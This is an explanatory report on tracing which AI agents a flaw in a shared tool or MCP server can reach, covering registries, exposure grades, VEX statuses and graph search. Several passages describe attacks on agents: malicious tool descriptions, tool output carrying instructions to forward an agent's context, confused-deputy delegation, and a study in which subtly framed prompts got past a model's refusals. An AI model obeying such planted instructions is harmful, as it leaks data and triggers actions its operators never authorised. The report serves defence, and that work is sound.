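# Blast-radius analysis after a vulnerability in a tool shared by many AI agents

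## Agents, shared tools and the registry idea

Blast-radius analysis means working out what a flaw in one part of a computer system can affect. Security teams have long done it for ordinary software. It now matters for AI agents too, because organisations run many agents that share components. When someone announces a flaw in a tool, the organisation has to find out which of its agents use that tool.

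Many financial institutions struggle to establish which agents are in production across their business units and what those agents are allowed to do, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Scale helps explain why. At BNY, a US bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. Stripe, a payments company, connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools.

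One proposed remedy is a registry, a central record of shared parts and the agents that use each one. When a part turns out to have a flaw, someone can look up which agents use it.

### An agent that reads invoices

An agent here is a deployed system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 note from the US standards institute NIST, describes agents similarly, as general-purpose models surrounded by software scaffolding that lets them act instead of only producing text.

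A company's accounts department might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives as a PDF, the agent calls one tool to extract the text, another to find the matching purchase order in a database, and a third to submit a payment for approval. Each tool is a named function that takes inputs in a fixed format and returns a result. The model selects the tool and its inputs, but the tool itself is usually conventional code. If that code has a bug, every agent that calls the tool is exposed to it.

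It is easier for a company to run one PDF reader on a tool server, a program that offers one or more tools to agents, than to write a new reader for every agent. Agents often reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a single replacement for the custom connection that each new data source used to require. The protocol's documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the exchange. A client, the connecting piece inside the agent's application, requests the server's list of tools. The model selects one, the client sends the call, and the result goes back to the model. The server can also notify the client that its list has changed, so an agent may gain or lose a tool without anyone editing the agent.

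MCP is in heavy use. In its July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month. (That is not a count of agents, since automated builds download the same kit over and over.)

The tool server in turn relies on software packages, which are bundles of reusable code, often written by outsiders. The PDF reader probably uses one to parse files, so the invoice agent depends on code that its builders may never have heard of. A "component" is any part that can carry a flaw, whether a package, a tool server or a tool.

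### How news of a flaw arrives

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make software do what its owner did not intend. Suppose the parsing package has one that makes it run code hidden in a specially constructed PDF. The package's maintainers publish a security advisory, which lists the package, the affected versions and the fixed version, if there is one. The flaw will usually also have an identifier from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a number.

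The maintainers cannot list the invoice agent in the advisory because they do not know it exists. The company itself has to establish that the tool server contains the affected package, that the server offers the PDF reader, and that the invoice agent calls the reader.

The early links are familiar from conventional software. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages inside a product. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that anyone who learns of a vulnerable package can use these lists to check which products include it. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes an automated version, in which software generates the list, matches it against the CVE database and adds an estimate of how likely exploitation is. The link from tool to agent is newer. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues for extending bills of materials to record which agents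 can invoke which tools. A binding is a recorded link of this kind, showing that a given agent uses a given version of a component.

Some flaws are not in any package. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that a third-party MCP server is more than an installed package, because it presents the model with tool names and plain-language descriptions that affect how the agent plans. Whoever controls that text can steer the agent even when every package is up to date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case in which an attacker makes a routine-looking update to a shared tool. The tool still returns the data agents expect, but adds an instruction to forward a copy of the agent's context to some address. Such a case may have no CVE identifier to search for, so an organisation needs to be able to start its search from a server or a tool as well as from a package.

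Many authors measure blast radius outward from a single agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, lists it with autonomy and reversibility among the properties that decide an agent's risk tier. This report measures blast radius from the flaw. Its breadth is the set of agents the flaw can reach, and its depth is what an attacker could do through each of them. A flawed PDF reader is a smaller problem behind an agent that only drafts summaries than behind one that can propose payments. Any agent with a direct or indirect path to the flawed component counts as exposed, though some are more exposed than others.

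### Capabilities, and why they are not tools

The registry idea grew out of work on model risk management, the discipline banks have long applied to their statistical models. It requires them to list each model, validate it before use and review it on a schedule. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, argue that this approach will not scale if reviewers have to validate every agentic workflow separately. They propose breaking the workflows into reusable capabilities and validating those.

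A capability, in their account, is a bounded class of actions together with its authority, constraints and evidence requirements. Authority covers which tools and resources the capability may use, and to what extent. For extracting text from invoices, that might be the PDF reader and read access to one inbox. Constraints are rules that the surrounding system must enforce, such as required approvals or prohibited sequences of steps. A sensible constraint for invoices would be that a person must approve any change to a supplier's bank details that comes from a PDF. Evidence is the metrics, thresholds and logs that reviewers need to validate the capability and then monitor it, perhaps including an error rate on a set of test invoices.

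The paper defines "capability" slightly inconsistently. In the introduction, a capability is a class of actions, but in the formal definition it is "an AI component" that executes such actions. The introduction's definition fits the rest of the paper better, since the paper also describes capabilities as bounded permissions and lets the same capability run under different authority in different workflows. A general registry entry for "text extraction" is therefore not enough to determine how much damage a particular agent could do with it.

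Szpruch and colleagues call governing tools directly brittle, because swapping one tool for another requires a new validation and because the approach misses risks that come from how a workflow uses the tool. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) had already made a similar case in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They note that many tools can serve one capability, listing four interchangeable products for searching the web, and that one tool can serve many capabilities. Their example of the latter is GitHub's MCP server, through which an agent can both commit code and read other people's proposed changes. That server offers several tools, but a single tool can also serve many capabilities. One that runs arbitrary code, for example, can serve almost any purpose. Khoo, Foo and Lee argue that controls written for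 each tool would be too granular and would soon be obsolete.

That is a good argument about validation. It causes trouble for anyone tracing a flaw, as a made-up company with four agents and two PDF readers shows:

| Agent | Capability | Tool it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Extract text from documents | PDF reader A |
| Expenses agent | Extract text from documents | PDF reader A |
| Contract agent | Extract text from documents | PDF reader B |
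| Archive agent | Convert files to other formats | PDF reader A |

Suppose reader A has a flaw. Someone who knows that reader A extracts text searches for agents by that capability and gets the invoice, expenses and contract agents. The contract agent doesn't use reader A, so checking it wastes an afternoon. The archive agent does use reader A but is missing from the list, which is much worse because nobody will check it.

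Capabilities suit validation because they stay the same when the underlying tools change, which also makes them a poor search key when the flaw is in a tool. The search works only if the record also shows which tool each agent uses. The definition by Szpruch and colleagues includes permitted tools, but an agent might not use every tool it is permitted to use. If the text-extraction capability permits both readers, its entry doesn't show which one the contract agent calls.

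### Inventory, registry, public catalogue

An inventory records which agents and components exist. A registry is an inventory that also records which components the organisation has approved, who owns them and which agents use them. The company's inventory might list an invoice agent and PDF reader A without showing whether the agent uses the reader. Its registry would also show that the finance systems team owns the reader, security approved a particular version, and three agents call it.

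Authors do not use these names consistently. Szpruch and colleagues call the governed inventory for agentic systems a "capability catalogue", while *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* puts an "agent register" in place of a bank's model inventory. A system's name is therefore a weak guide to whether it can support a blast-radius search, which depends on whether the system holds bindings and whether they are correct. Even a well-kept registry will miss an agent that is in use but unregistered.

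A public catalogue, by contrast, is where developers look for tools to use. The best-known example in this field is confusingly named the MCP Registry. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched it as a preview in September 2025. It is an open catalogue of publicly available MCP servers, with information reported by the servers' maintainers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, its documentation, describes it as a repository of metadata and warns that data may be reset during the preview.

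Such a catalogue can help an organisation identify a server, but it cannot list the exposed agents, because the maintainers who fill it in do not have that information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that the operator of a shared server does not know which agents will connect to it, and that the agents have no connection to one another except their reliance on the server. The moderators of the MCP Registry can take down the entry for a malicious server, but that mostly protects developers who have not yet found it. A company whose agents are already connected still has to find those agents itself. The project expects enterprises to build private sub-registries on top of the public one, and those could hold bindings if their owners chose to add them.

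### Where the claim comes from

The claim that a registry speeds up blast-radius analysis is weakly sourced. It appears in Visual Summary's *Runtime Governance for Agentic AI*, an undated web summary of the Szpruch paper on the site of Bhaskarjit Sarmah, who apparently wrote the summary. Sarmah writes that when a shared capability has a vulnerability, the organisation must assess every deployed agent using that capability, and that the registry "enables rapid blast-radius analysis". Sarmah contrasts this with per-model review, where an organisation validates each model or agent separately and a vulnerability in an underlying tool might not surface until reviewers have worked through the models one by one. Sarmah offers no case, count or timing to support either claim.

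The wording also switches from a flaw in a shared capability to a flaw in an underlying tool without distinguishing them. A search for one may not find the other, as the example of the four-agent company shows.

None of this should be attributed to Szpruch and colleagues, who never use the phrase "blast radius". They write that each catalogue entry specifies what a capability does, its authority, its constraints, the evidence behind it and where the organisation has deployed it. A search would need the deployment locations, but they mention these only in passing, as part of a foundation for reuse, challenge and oversight. The tracing they discuss at length runs in the opposite direction, from a failure in one workflow back to the capability, interaction or tool boundary that caused it, so that a fix can benefit every workflow relying on the same capability. Sarmah's claim is a small and reasonable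 extension of this work.

The summary also lists a "Trajectory Registry" as the fourth step of the programme and presents it as the key innovation, but the paper's fourth step is integration testing. The summary treats four types of capability as exhaustive, whereas in the paper four capabilities are only what three example workflows have in common.

The September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Szpruch and colleagues gives the idea better support. They propose a Profile for each agent, a record of evidence that the agent stays within stated limits, but they see a weakness when many agents come from one platform. A fault in a shared catalogue entry would appear "in every agent at once and in none of their Profiles". They would therefore require such a platform to keep a closed, versioned registry of skills and tools. They would also require what they call change impact mapping, which means tracking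 the relationships between components precisely enough that an update to one component invalidates only the Profiles that depend on it.

Their purpose is to avoid needless re-approval, but the same mapping would also show which agents to check when a tool is flawed. Searching individual Profiles with software might also help an organisation find these agents, since each Profile has to identify the agent's tools and MCP servers. On these platforms, however, the available tools can differ from one session to the next, so a list drawn up in advance may not match what an agent actually called.

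## What makes an agent exposed

In the made-up company, three agents use PDF reader A, so a flaw in that reader has a breadth of at least three. The depth differs by agent. An attacker who takes over the archive agent might be able to corrupt some converted files. One who takes over the invoice agent can read supplier correspondence and submit a false payment for approval.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes depth in three ways. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access or trigger, including data, systems, actions and outside destinations. Its effective blast radius is the harm that current security controls would still allow. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

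The invoice agent's reachable surface includes the inbox, the purchase-order database and the payment tool. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent can only propose payments, but the approval step doesn't protect the inbox. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies: a required approval can stop a reply from being sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

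These measures describe one deployment at a time. When responders judge how severe an incident is, OpenAI tells them to consider whether other deployments may be exposed, as well as what changed and what remains active.

Tracing a particular flaw requires adjusting the measures slightly, because the flawed component may contain some of the controls. Suppose the PDF reader enforces the rule that the invoice agent may open files from only one folder. A flaw that lets an attacker run code in the reader removes that rule. The attacker's code also runs with the tool server's credentials, which may grant more access than any single agent's permissions. The depth of a flaw is therefore the harm still possible under the controls that the flaw doesn't disable.

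### Five grades of exposure

"Exposed" can mean anything from an old registry entry to a theft in progress. The table separates five grades of exposure, using a hypothetical flaw in the part of PDF reader A that opens embedded attachments.

| Grade | Example | Evidence that establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to the component | The registry links the expenses agent to reader A | A binding in the registry or the agent's configuration |
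| Running an affected version | The live server runs version 2.3, and the advisory covers 2.0 to 2.4 | The version on the running server, compared with the advisory |
| Able to reach the flawed function | The agent can submit PDFs with attachments, and the reader opens them | Analysis of the code and its settings, or a safe test |
| Having called it | The agent processed an invoice with an attachment last Tuesday | Logs from both the agent and the tool server |
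| Compromised | The attachment ran code that copied the supplier database | Signs of the effect, such as an unexplained transfer or a changed record |

A binding is supposed to name a version, but someone may have updated the server since the last edit to the registry. Running an affected version is therefore a separate grade of exposure, and confirming it requires evidence from the live system.

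In ordinary software, checking whether a project can reach the flawed function, and not just whether it has the flawed version, removes many false alarms. For *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) collected 75 cases in which a popular open-source project depended on a package with a known vulnerability. Security experts found that the vulnerability affected the project in only 22 cases. In 38 of the others, the project could not reach the vulnerable code. The cases are not a random sample, because in each one someone had proposed a dependency change in response to a CVE. They also don't measure AI agents. Shi and colleagues warn that reachable code is not always exploitable, because exploitation may depend on configuration or the surrounding environment.

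Each of those judgements took an expert about half an hour, which is a lot of time for an organisation with hundreds of agents to check. Language models can do some of the work. Shi and colleagues tested nine of them. The figures for the two best imply that, on average, GPT-5.5 missed about six of the 22 affected projects and raised about two false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer than three but raised about six false alarms. Either model is useful for deciding which agents to look at first. Missed cases matter more than false alarms when ruling agents out, so a person should check before anyone treats an agent as safe.

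Evidence of a call comes from logs. OpenAI recommends recording, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent carried it out, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result and its material effect. An agent's log may show that it called the PDF reader but not that the reader opened an attachment, so the tool server's log matters too. An empty log is weak evidence that no call was made unless logging covered the whole period the affected version was running.

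Calling the vulnerable tool does not prove that an agent was compromised. The agent may have sent the tool only legitimate invoices, or another control may have stopped the attack. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish blocked attempts from attacks that had an unauthorised effect, which requires evidence of what happened downstream of the call.

### When "never called" does not mean safe

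With several kinds of flaw, an agent can reach one of the five grades without passing through all the earlier ones.

Some malicious code runs before the model has made any choice. Many package managers let a package run a script during installation, and importing a package usually runs some of its code. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, demonstrated a related attack on local copies of two real agents, using synthetic data. One agent loaded a saved Python object when it started, and the other loaded a search index stored in a similar format, and both formats can carry executable code. When the researchers tampered with the files, the code they inserted ran at startup without any tool call, so an agent like this can be compromised while its call log is empty. The attack requires write access to the file, for instance through a shared disk.

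An agent can also be exposed through its tool list, because a tool's description can influence a model that never calls the tool. A malicious description could tell the model to copy customer details into every search query, and the model might then do so through a sound search tool without ever calling the malicious one. Exposure to this kind of flaw therefore depends on whether the agent loaded the list while the malicious description was on it.

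Tool descriptions can also be wrong without steering the agent. According to earlier measurements that Santra and colleagues cite, 10% to 13% of MCP tool descriptions don't match what the code does. Some of these mismatches are presumably due to careless maintenance, but a reviewer still can't establish what a tool is able to do by reading its description.

An agent that lacks the flawed tool can still be exposed if it can reach the tool through another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Language models are prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. Suppose the company adds a help-desk agent that has no PDF reader but can forward files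 to the invoice agent. An attacker could send a malicious PDF to the help-desk agent, which could then forward it to the invoice agent. The help-desk agent is also at risk if it trusts the text that the compromised reader returns.

The help-desk agent has an indirect path, so it counts towards breadth. Its grade should apply to that path, not the whole agent, because an agent might have a harmless direct binding and a dangerous indirect one.

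This suggests asking early whether the flaw is triggered by installing the component, loading it, reading its description or calling it. The fact that an agent never called the component is much evidence about whether an attacker got in only if the flaw is triggered by a call. Even then, a later call could still trigger it.

### The four VEX statuses

Security teams already have a standard way to say whether a known vulnerability matters to a given product. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable statement that pairs a vulnerability with one or more products and assigns a status. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, allows four of them:

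- Not affected: the product needs no remedy for this vulnerability. The author has to give a justification or explain the impact.
- Affected: the vulnerability affects the product, and the author has to include a statement about what to do.
- Fixed: the product contains a fix.
- Under investigation: the author has not yet reached a final status.

There is no default status, so if nobody has written a statement about the archive agent, its status is missing, which does not mean "not affected".

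VEX was designed for software products, but third parties may also write VEX statements, so a company could write them about its own agents. The invoice agent would be the product and PDF reader A a subcomponent. CISA says VEX is commonly used to report that a product is not affected even though one of its subcomponents is. One statement can cover several products only if its status is correct for all of them, so the company may need separate statements for agents that share a reader.

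The statuses do not replace the grades. An agent that runs an affected version is "under investigation" if nobody has examined whether it can access the flawed function. An "affected" agent may or may not have been attacked, and a "fixed" agent may have lost its credentials to an attacker before the fix.

### Can "not affected" hold when a model chooses the calls?

An agent can have the VEX status "not affected" if the reason lies outside the model. CISA lists five standard justifications for this status: the component is absent, the component is present without the vulnerable code, the vulnerable code is never executed, an adversary cannot control the vulnerable code, or built-in protections already prevent exploitation. Alrich (2023), a member of the working group behind VEX, points out that the last three require someone to prove a negative.

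The absence of the vulnerable package can rule out exposure for agents too. If the contract agent's reader does not contain the package, nothing the model chooses to do can add it. The company must still keep the agent's tool list from changing, since an MCP server can offer new tools during a session, and check that no other agent gives it an indirect path to the package.

The execution-path justification is harder. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), which explains the justifications in detail, reserves it for code that can never run in the context of the application. Its example is software that used the OpenSSL package only to generate random numbers. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in another part of OpenSSL, could not affect it. An agent can qualify in the same way. If PDF reader A contains a flawed signature checker that none of its tools ever use, the model has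 no way to select it. (An agent with a tool for running arbitrary commands on the same machine would be an exception.)

This justification fails once a tool on the agent's list relies on a flawed function, even if the agent has never called the tool or has been instructed not to. CISA warns against assuming a single path of execution, because an attacker may be able to divert it. A sentence in an email can be enough to divert an agent. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence.

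The justification about adversary control is ambiguous for AI agents. CISA permits it when an attacker could not exploit the code "without exploiting at least one other vulnerability", but it is unclear whether prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model reads, counts as another vulnerability. Prompt injection is better treated as a standing condition of any agent that takes in untrusted content. Santra and colleagues note that a prompt has no boundary between data and instructions, so any such content may act as an instruction. If prompt injection counted as a separate vulnerability, a company could declare almost any agent "not affected" on the ground that the attacker would first have to mislead the model.

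CISA accepts only built-in protections that an attacker cannot subvert and a user cannot disable. A gateway that strips attachments from every PDF might qualify, but a model's tendency to refuse suspicious requests does not, because an attacker may get past it by rephrasing the request. Santra and colleagues built ten working exploits and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model with heavy safety training. The model blocked the blunt attempts, but all ten exploits succeeded once the researchers framed the prompts more subtly. They did not try larger models, so this doesn't establish how often a stronger one would refuse.

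CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) Status Justification Document (June 2022)* (2022) is dated, and its download page now carries a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy. The 2023 requirements still include its five justifications.

Researchers have tried to make the reachability question easier to answer. Ordinary analysis follows data through a program by reading its code, but it can't follow data through a call to a language model because no code describes how the prompt becomes the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude workarounds. An analyst can assume that everything in the prompt influences the output, which produces false alarms, or that nothing does, which misses real flaws. One flaw in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, depended on whether the model would turn an attacker's message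 into a command that the agent then ran.

Their own method, PRISM, labels each piece of text inserted into a prompt by how much of its content survives in the output, from a verbatim copy to no trace, and by whether the output is prose, structured data or something executable. Xu and colleagues built the scheme from 8,119 pairs of inserted text and output. They then used it to track untrusted data and measured the results with F1, which penalises both missed flows and false alarms. PRISM scored 81.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best rival method and 47.5% for assuming that everything passes through. On six real OpenClaw flaws, it flagged every vulnerable flow and raised no alarms on the patched versions.

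That is a large improvement for deciding what to inspect, but it isn't enough to support a claim that code can "never" run. The researchers built the labels by running prompts with plausible values inferred from the surrounding code. A model that doesn't act on an ordinary filename may act on one that an attacker has written for it. When the only reason for calling an agent safe is that its model probably won't make the call, the accurate status is "affected" if the path exists and "under investigation" if nobody knows whether it does.

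### Tools that are harmless until combined

Depth also depends on which other tools an agent has. Santra and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two tools. The first, `get_news`, uses an access token to log in to a news service and fetch headlines, and keeps a copy of the token in memory that both tools share. The second, `sync_prefs`, sends the contents of that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences.

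`get_news` sends a token to the service the token belongs to, and `sync_prefs` sends preferences to a preferences server. Each tool would probably pass review on its own. But if the model calls `get_news` and then `sync_prefs`, the token goes to the preferences server, which should not receive it. If the model calls them in the opposite order, the first synchronisation leaks nothing.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the preferences server. Looking up every agent bound to `sync_prefs` gives the breadth. An agent with only that tool might lose a language setting, while an agent that also has `get_news` might lose a credential. Because the depth differs for each agent, a registry entry for `sync_prefs` alone could not record it correctly. OpenAI advises companies to review capabilities both alone and in combination, citing access to sensitive data paired with the ability to send messages outside.

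ACaM tries to find such combinations before deployment. It analyses an agent's source code to identify its tools, its control loop and the channels through which data moves, such as files, shared memory and network calls. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. It then uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to trace secrets outward and untrusted data inward towards the agent's model. A language model judges only what the code's structure cannot settle, such as whether a condition is a privilege check, and it cannot overrule facts established by the static analysis. The result is a graph that an analyst can search for paths, such as one from a secret to an outside server.

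Nobody can know in advance which tools the model will call, or in what order, so ACaM assumes that once a tool's output brings untrusted or secret data into the model's context, every tool the model can reach may receive that data. This is the right assumption for a search meant to find every exposed agent, although it can produce false alarms.

Santra and colleagues gathered 43 agents from public code repositories, nine of them multi-agent systems. To build a test set with known answers, they took ten of these agents and made 14 altered versions, adding one or two hidden routes for leaking a secret to each but leaving the tool descriptions unchanged. They labelled the capabilities of all 24 by hand and compared ACaM with its own static analysis alone and with language models alone.

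| Test | ACaM | Static analysis alone | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what each part of an agent can do (F1, averaged over classes) | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| Reconstructing the planted leaks (score out of 1) | 0.980 | 0.342 at best | 0.903 at best |

The static tools in the second row are existing products rather than ACaM's own analysis, so the two rows make slightly different comparisons. The leak score gives partial credit for seven facts about each leak, including the secret, the exit point and the sequence of steps between them. Language models usually found the secret and the exit point, but they failed to recover the full sequence 40% of the time, against 7% for ACaM. Someone needs that sequence to see that several harmless-looking tools form one leak.

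The high scores deserve some caution because the researchers designed the planted leaks themselves, and all 14 altered agents descend from the same ten originals. The search of the 43 unaltered agents is a more realistic test. ACaM reported 123 critical paths in them involving code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. It also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, mostly routes for prompt injection, but the researchers relied on another language model to check those. Only the ten working exploits, in nine agents, establish that an attacker could complete an attack.

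One agent had five entry points leading to the same unrestricted code interpreter. Blocking one would have left the other four open, so a company that marks an agent "not affected" after blocking only one entry point may be wrong.

The analysis costs about 77 cents and takes about a minute per agent, so it is practical to repeat when an agent's tools change. It needs the source code, which so far has to be in Python. ACaM excludes remote tools whose code it can't inspect, and it marks constructs it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe. If the preferences server belongs to an outside vendor, the company can establish what its agents send there, but it has to ask the vendor what happens to that data afterward.

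## Tracing a flaw from component to agents

Santra and colleagues' graph maps the inside of one agent at a time. To find every agent that a flaw in a shared tool can reach, an organisation needs a map of how all its agents and components connect. A registry that holds bindings already contains most of that map.

### The dependency graph

A directed graph consists of nodes and one-way links between them. In this one, the nodes are packages, tool servers, tools, capabilities and agents, and every link means "uses". One chain of links for the invoice agent looks like this:

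invoice agent → text extraction → PDF reader A → document server → parsing package

Someone who starts at the package and follows the links backwards arrives at the invoice agent.

A capability can permit tools that an agent never calls, so the graph also needs the bindings, which link each agent directly to the tools it uses. Following the bindings back from reader A gives the agents that use it today. Agents found only through the capability links, such as the contract agent, belong on a separate watch list because they could switch to reader A without a new approval.

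Tools on the same server may not be isolated from one another. Suppose the document server also offers a spreadsheet reader. An attacker who uses a malicious PDF to run code on the server may be able to alter the spreadsheet reader's results too. The search should therefore go from the package to the server, then to every tool on it, including tools that never open a PDF.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a similar graph for skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that an agent can load. It records each skill's available versions, what each version depends on, which other skills it conflicts with, and what access it needs, such as to files or the network. The paper uses the graph to choose a set of versions that work together without exceeding the permitted access. Tracing a flaw means following the same kind of dependency links in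 reverse.

The dependency chain between a skill and a flawed component can be long. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found 3,413 skills that carried axios, a popular package for making web requests. Only 68 used it directly. The other 98% inherited it through another dependency, so a search of direct dependencies would have missed them. Likewise, 27 of the 29 skills that reached an MCP service with a publicly reported vulnerability did so indirectly.

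### The search in seven steps

1. Match the advisory to components in the registry, and note which versions it covers.
2. Follow the "uses" links backwards from those components to agents.
3. Merge duplicates, so that each agent appears once, along with every link that led to it.
4. Add the agents that call an exposed agent, then the agents that call those, until no new ones turn up.
5. Remove an agent if all its routes lead to fixed versions.
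6. Check the call logs to see which of the remaining agents have called the flawed function.
7. Rank the agents by authority.

The first five steps produce the list of agents. The last two set the order in which to deal with them and should not remove any agents from the list.

### Matching the advisory

Matching by name is unreliable. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a search for "MCP" in the US National Vulnerability Database that returned 116 entries. Two of the researchers reviewed them and found that only 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers.

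Packages are easier to trace than tool servers because an advisory normally gives the exact package name and the system that distributes it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that MCP servers have no vulnerability database and no standard configuration file to scan for. The most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the repositories that configured their servers through a file, so a scanner that looks only for that name will miss most of those repositories.

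Developers often declare a range of versions instead of an exact one, so the declaration may not show whether a server is affected. For example, `^3.1.0` accepts version 3.1.0 or any later version that begins with 3. If an advisory lists 3.2.1 as the version that fixes the flaw, a server with this declaration could be running a version with or without the fix. A lockfile shows which, because it records the exact version that the installer chose for each package, including indirect dependencies.

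*KEVGraph* (2026), a tool for prioritising vulnerable packages, reads lockfiles for JavaScript and Python projects. Maven, a build system for Java, has no standard lockfile, so KEVGraph reads only the packages that a Maven project declares directly. It therefore under-counts indirect vulnerabilities, a limit stated in its documentation. It also skips a declared package if it can't work out the version from the file. An organisation tracing a flaw should instead keep a component with an unknown version on the list until someone has checked it.

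### Following the links

An agent's entry in the registry usually lists the tools it uses. To trace a flaw from a component to agents, the registry also needs an index that lists everything that uses each component. Software can build this index in one pass through the links.

The search keeps a list of nodes to check, which at first contains only the flawed component. It takes a node off the list, looks up everything that uses it, and adds any node it hasn't already found. It repeats this until the list is empty. If it handles nodes in the order they were added, it is called a breadth-first search.

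The search adds each node to the list at most once and follows each link at most once, so the time it takes on a graph with *N* nodes and *L* links is at most proportional to *N* + *L*. Marking nodes as seen also keeps the search from running forever when two agents call each other.

Step 3 keeps the links instead of a list of routes because listing every route separately would be much slower. For example, ten layers of two nodes each, in which every node uses both nodes in the layer below, have only 20 nodes and 36 links but 1,024 routes from top to bottom. Each extra layer doubles the number of routes. Anyone who needs a particular route can reconstruct it from the links.

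A laptop can search a graph with a million links in seconds, but people may need days to check versions and read logs.

Step 4 applies the same procedure to agents that call other agents, since calling an agent is a way of using it. The help-desk agent is on the list because it can forward files to the invoice agent. Harm can also travel the other way, from an exposed agent to an agent it calls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that summarise a poisoned response and pass the summary, with the attacker's instructions still in it, to another agent in the same organisation or at a partner organisation.

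A backward search won't find the agent that receives such a summary unless that agent has its own route to the flaw. Finding it requires a forward search, from the exposed agent to the agents it calls. If an organisation's agents often call one another, a forward search from every exposed agent could list almost every agent, so it is probably better to search forward only from agents that show signs of compromise.

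### Checking versions and logs

The first search ignores versions because the registry may be out of date. In step 5, someone checks which versions are running, deletes the links to fixed copies and repeats the search. Any agent that the second search doesn't reach comes off the list.

Repeating the search avoids two mistakes that are easy to make by hand. One is removing an agent because one of its servers has been fixed when another is still affected. The other is keeping an agent on the list when its only route to the flaw was through another agent that has since been fixed.

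Some components have no reliable version to check. *Skills Are Not Islands* traces part of the problem it found to installation instructions that don't specify a version, so the installer uses whichever version is available locally. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of how MCP servers change over time, notes that the protocol's public registry does not version tool definitions. If the flaw is a malicious tool description, an organisation would have to compare the text its agents loaded with the text in the warning.

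Step 6 also depends on knowing which function to look for. According to the documentation for dep-scan, an open-source scanner, databases of the vulnerable code behind each CVE are maintained by hand and often incomplete. The scanner first works out which code a project can reach, then compares the result with vulnerability data, so the reachability analysis can be ready before an advisory appears. If the advisory doesn't identify the function, the safest approach is to count any call to an affected tool.

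An attack on a running server affects every agent that shares it. Suppose the expenses agent submits a malicious PDF, and the attacker takes over the document server. The invoice agent will then get its results from a compromised program, even if it has never called the flawed function. If the server's log shows a successful attack, every agent connected to that copy of the server needs investigation, whatever the agent's own log shows.

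### Ranking by authority

Szpruch and colleagues distinguish five kinds of permitted action: reading, computing, updating internal records, releasing something externally, and committing a business action, such as making a payment. They treat a move from reading or computing to any of the other three as an increase in authority. Responders can use this distinction as a simple way to start sorting the list.

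The risk tiers depend mainly on authority and the consequences of failure. Greater autonomy, more contact with outside users and data, and actions that are harder to reverse all increase the risk. If two exposed agents can both make payments, responders should therefore start with the one that reads email from strangers.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record that contains much of the information needed for this ranking, including an agent's autonomy, approval rules, credential scope and ability to act on outside systems. But the record covers an agent's declared authority, and a flaw may give an attacker further authority through the tool server's credentials or through another agent to which the first can delegate work.

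*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* proposes a rule that would limit the problem with delegation: when one skill hands work to another, the second may have no more access than the first. However, the paper only outlines a design for enforcing this while an agent is running, and leaves the rest to future work. Until an organisation enforces a similar rule between its agents, it should rank each route by the greatest authority anywhere along it, including the server's credentials.

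Ranking agents one by one can also hide the total loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends treating failures as almost perfectly correlated when agents share a base model, with no allowance for diversification. The same caution makes sense for agents that share a tool server. If five exposed agents can each pay £10,000 without approval, the organisation should plan for a loss of £50,000, because one attacker could use all five.

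### An invented example: a bank with 60 agents

In this invented example, a bank has 60 registered agents, and a library that parses documents turns out to have a flaw. Three tool servers contain the library: a document server with 18 agent bindings, a statement importer with nine and an email reader with seven. The bank runs several copies of each server, and some teams have already installed the fix.

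| Step | What the bank finds | Agents on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the advisory | The library is in three tool servers | None yet |
| 2. Follow the links backwards | 18 + 9 + 7 = 34 bindings | 34 entries, with duplicates |
| 3. Merge duplicates | Four agents use two servers each | 30 |
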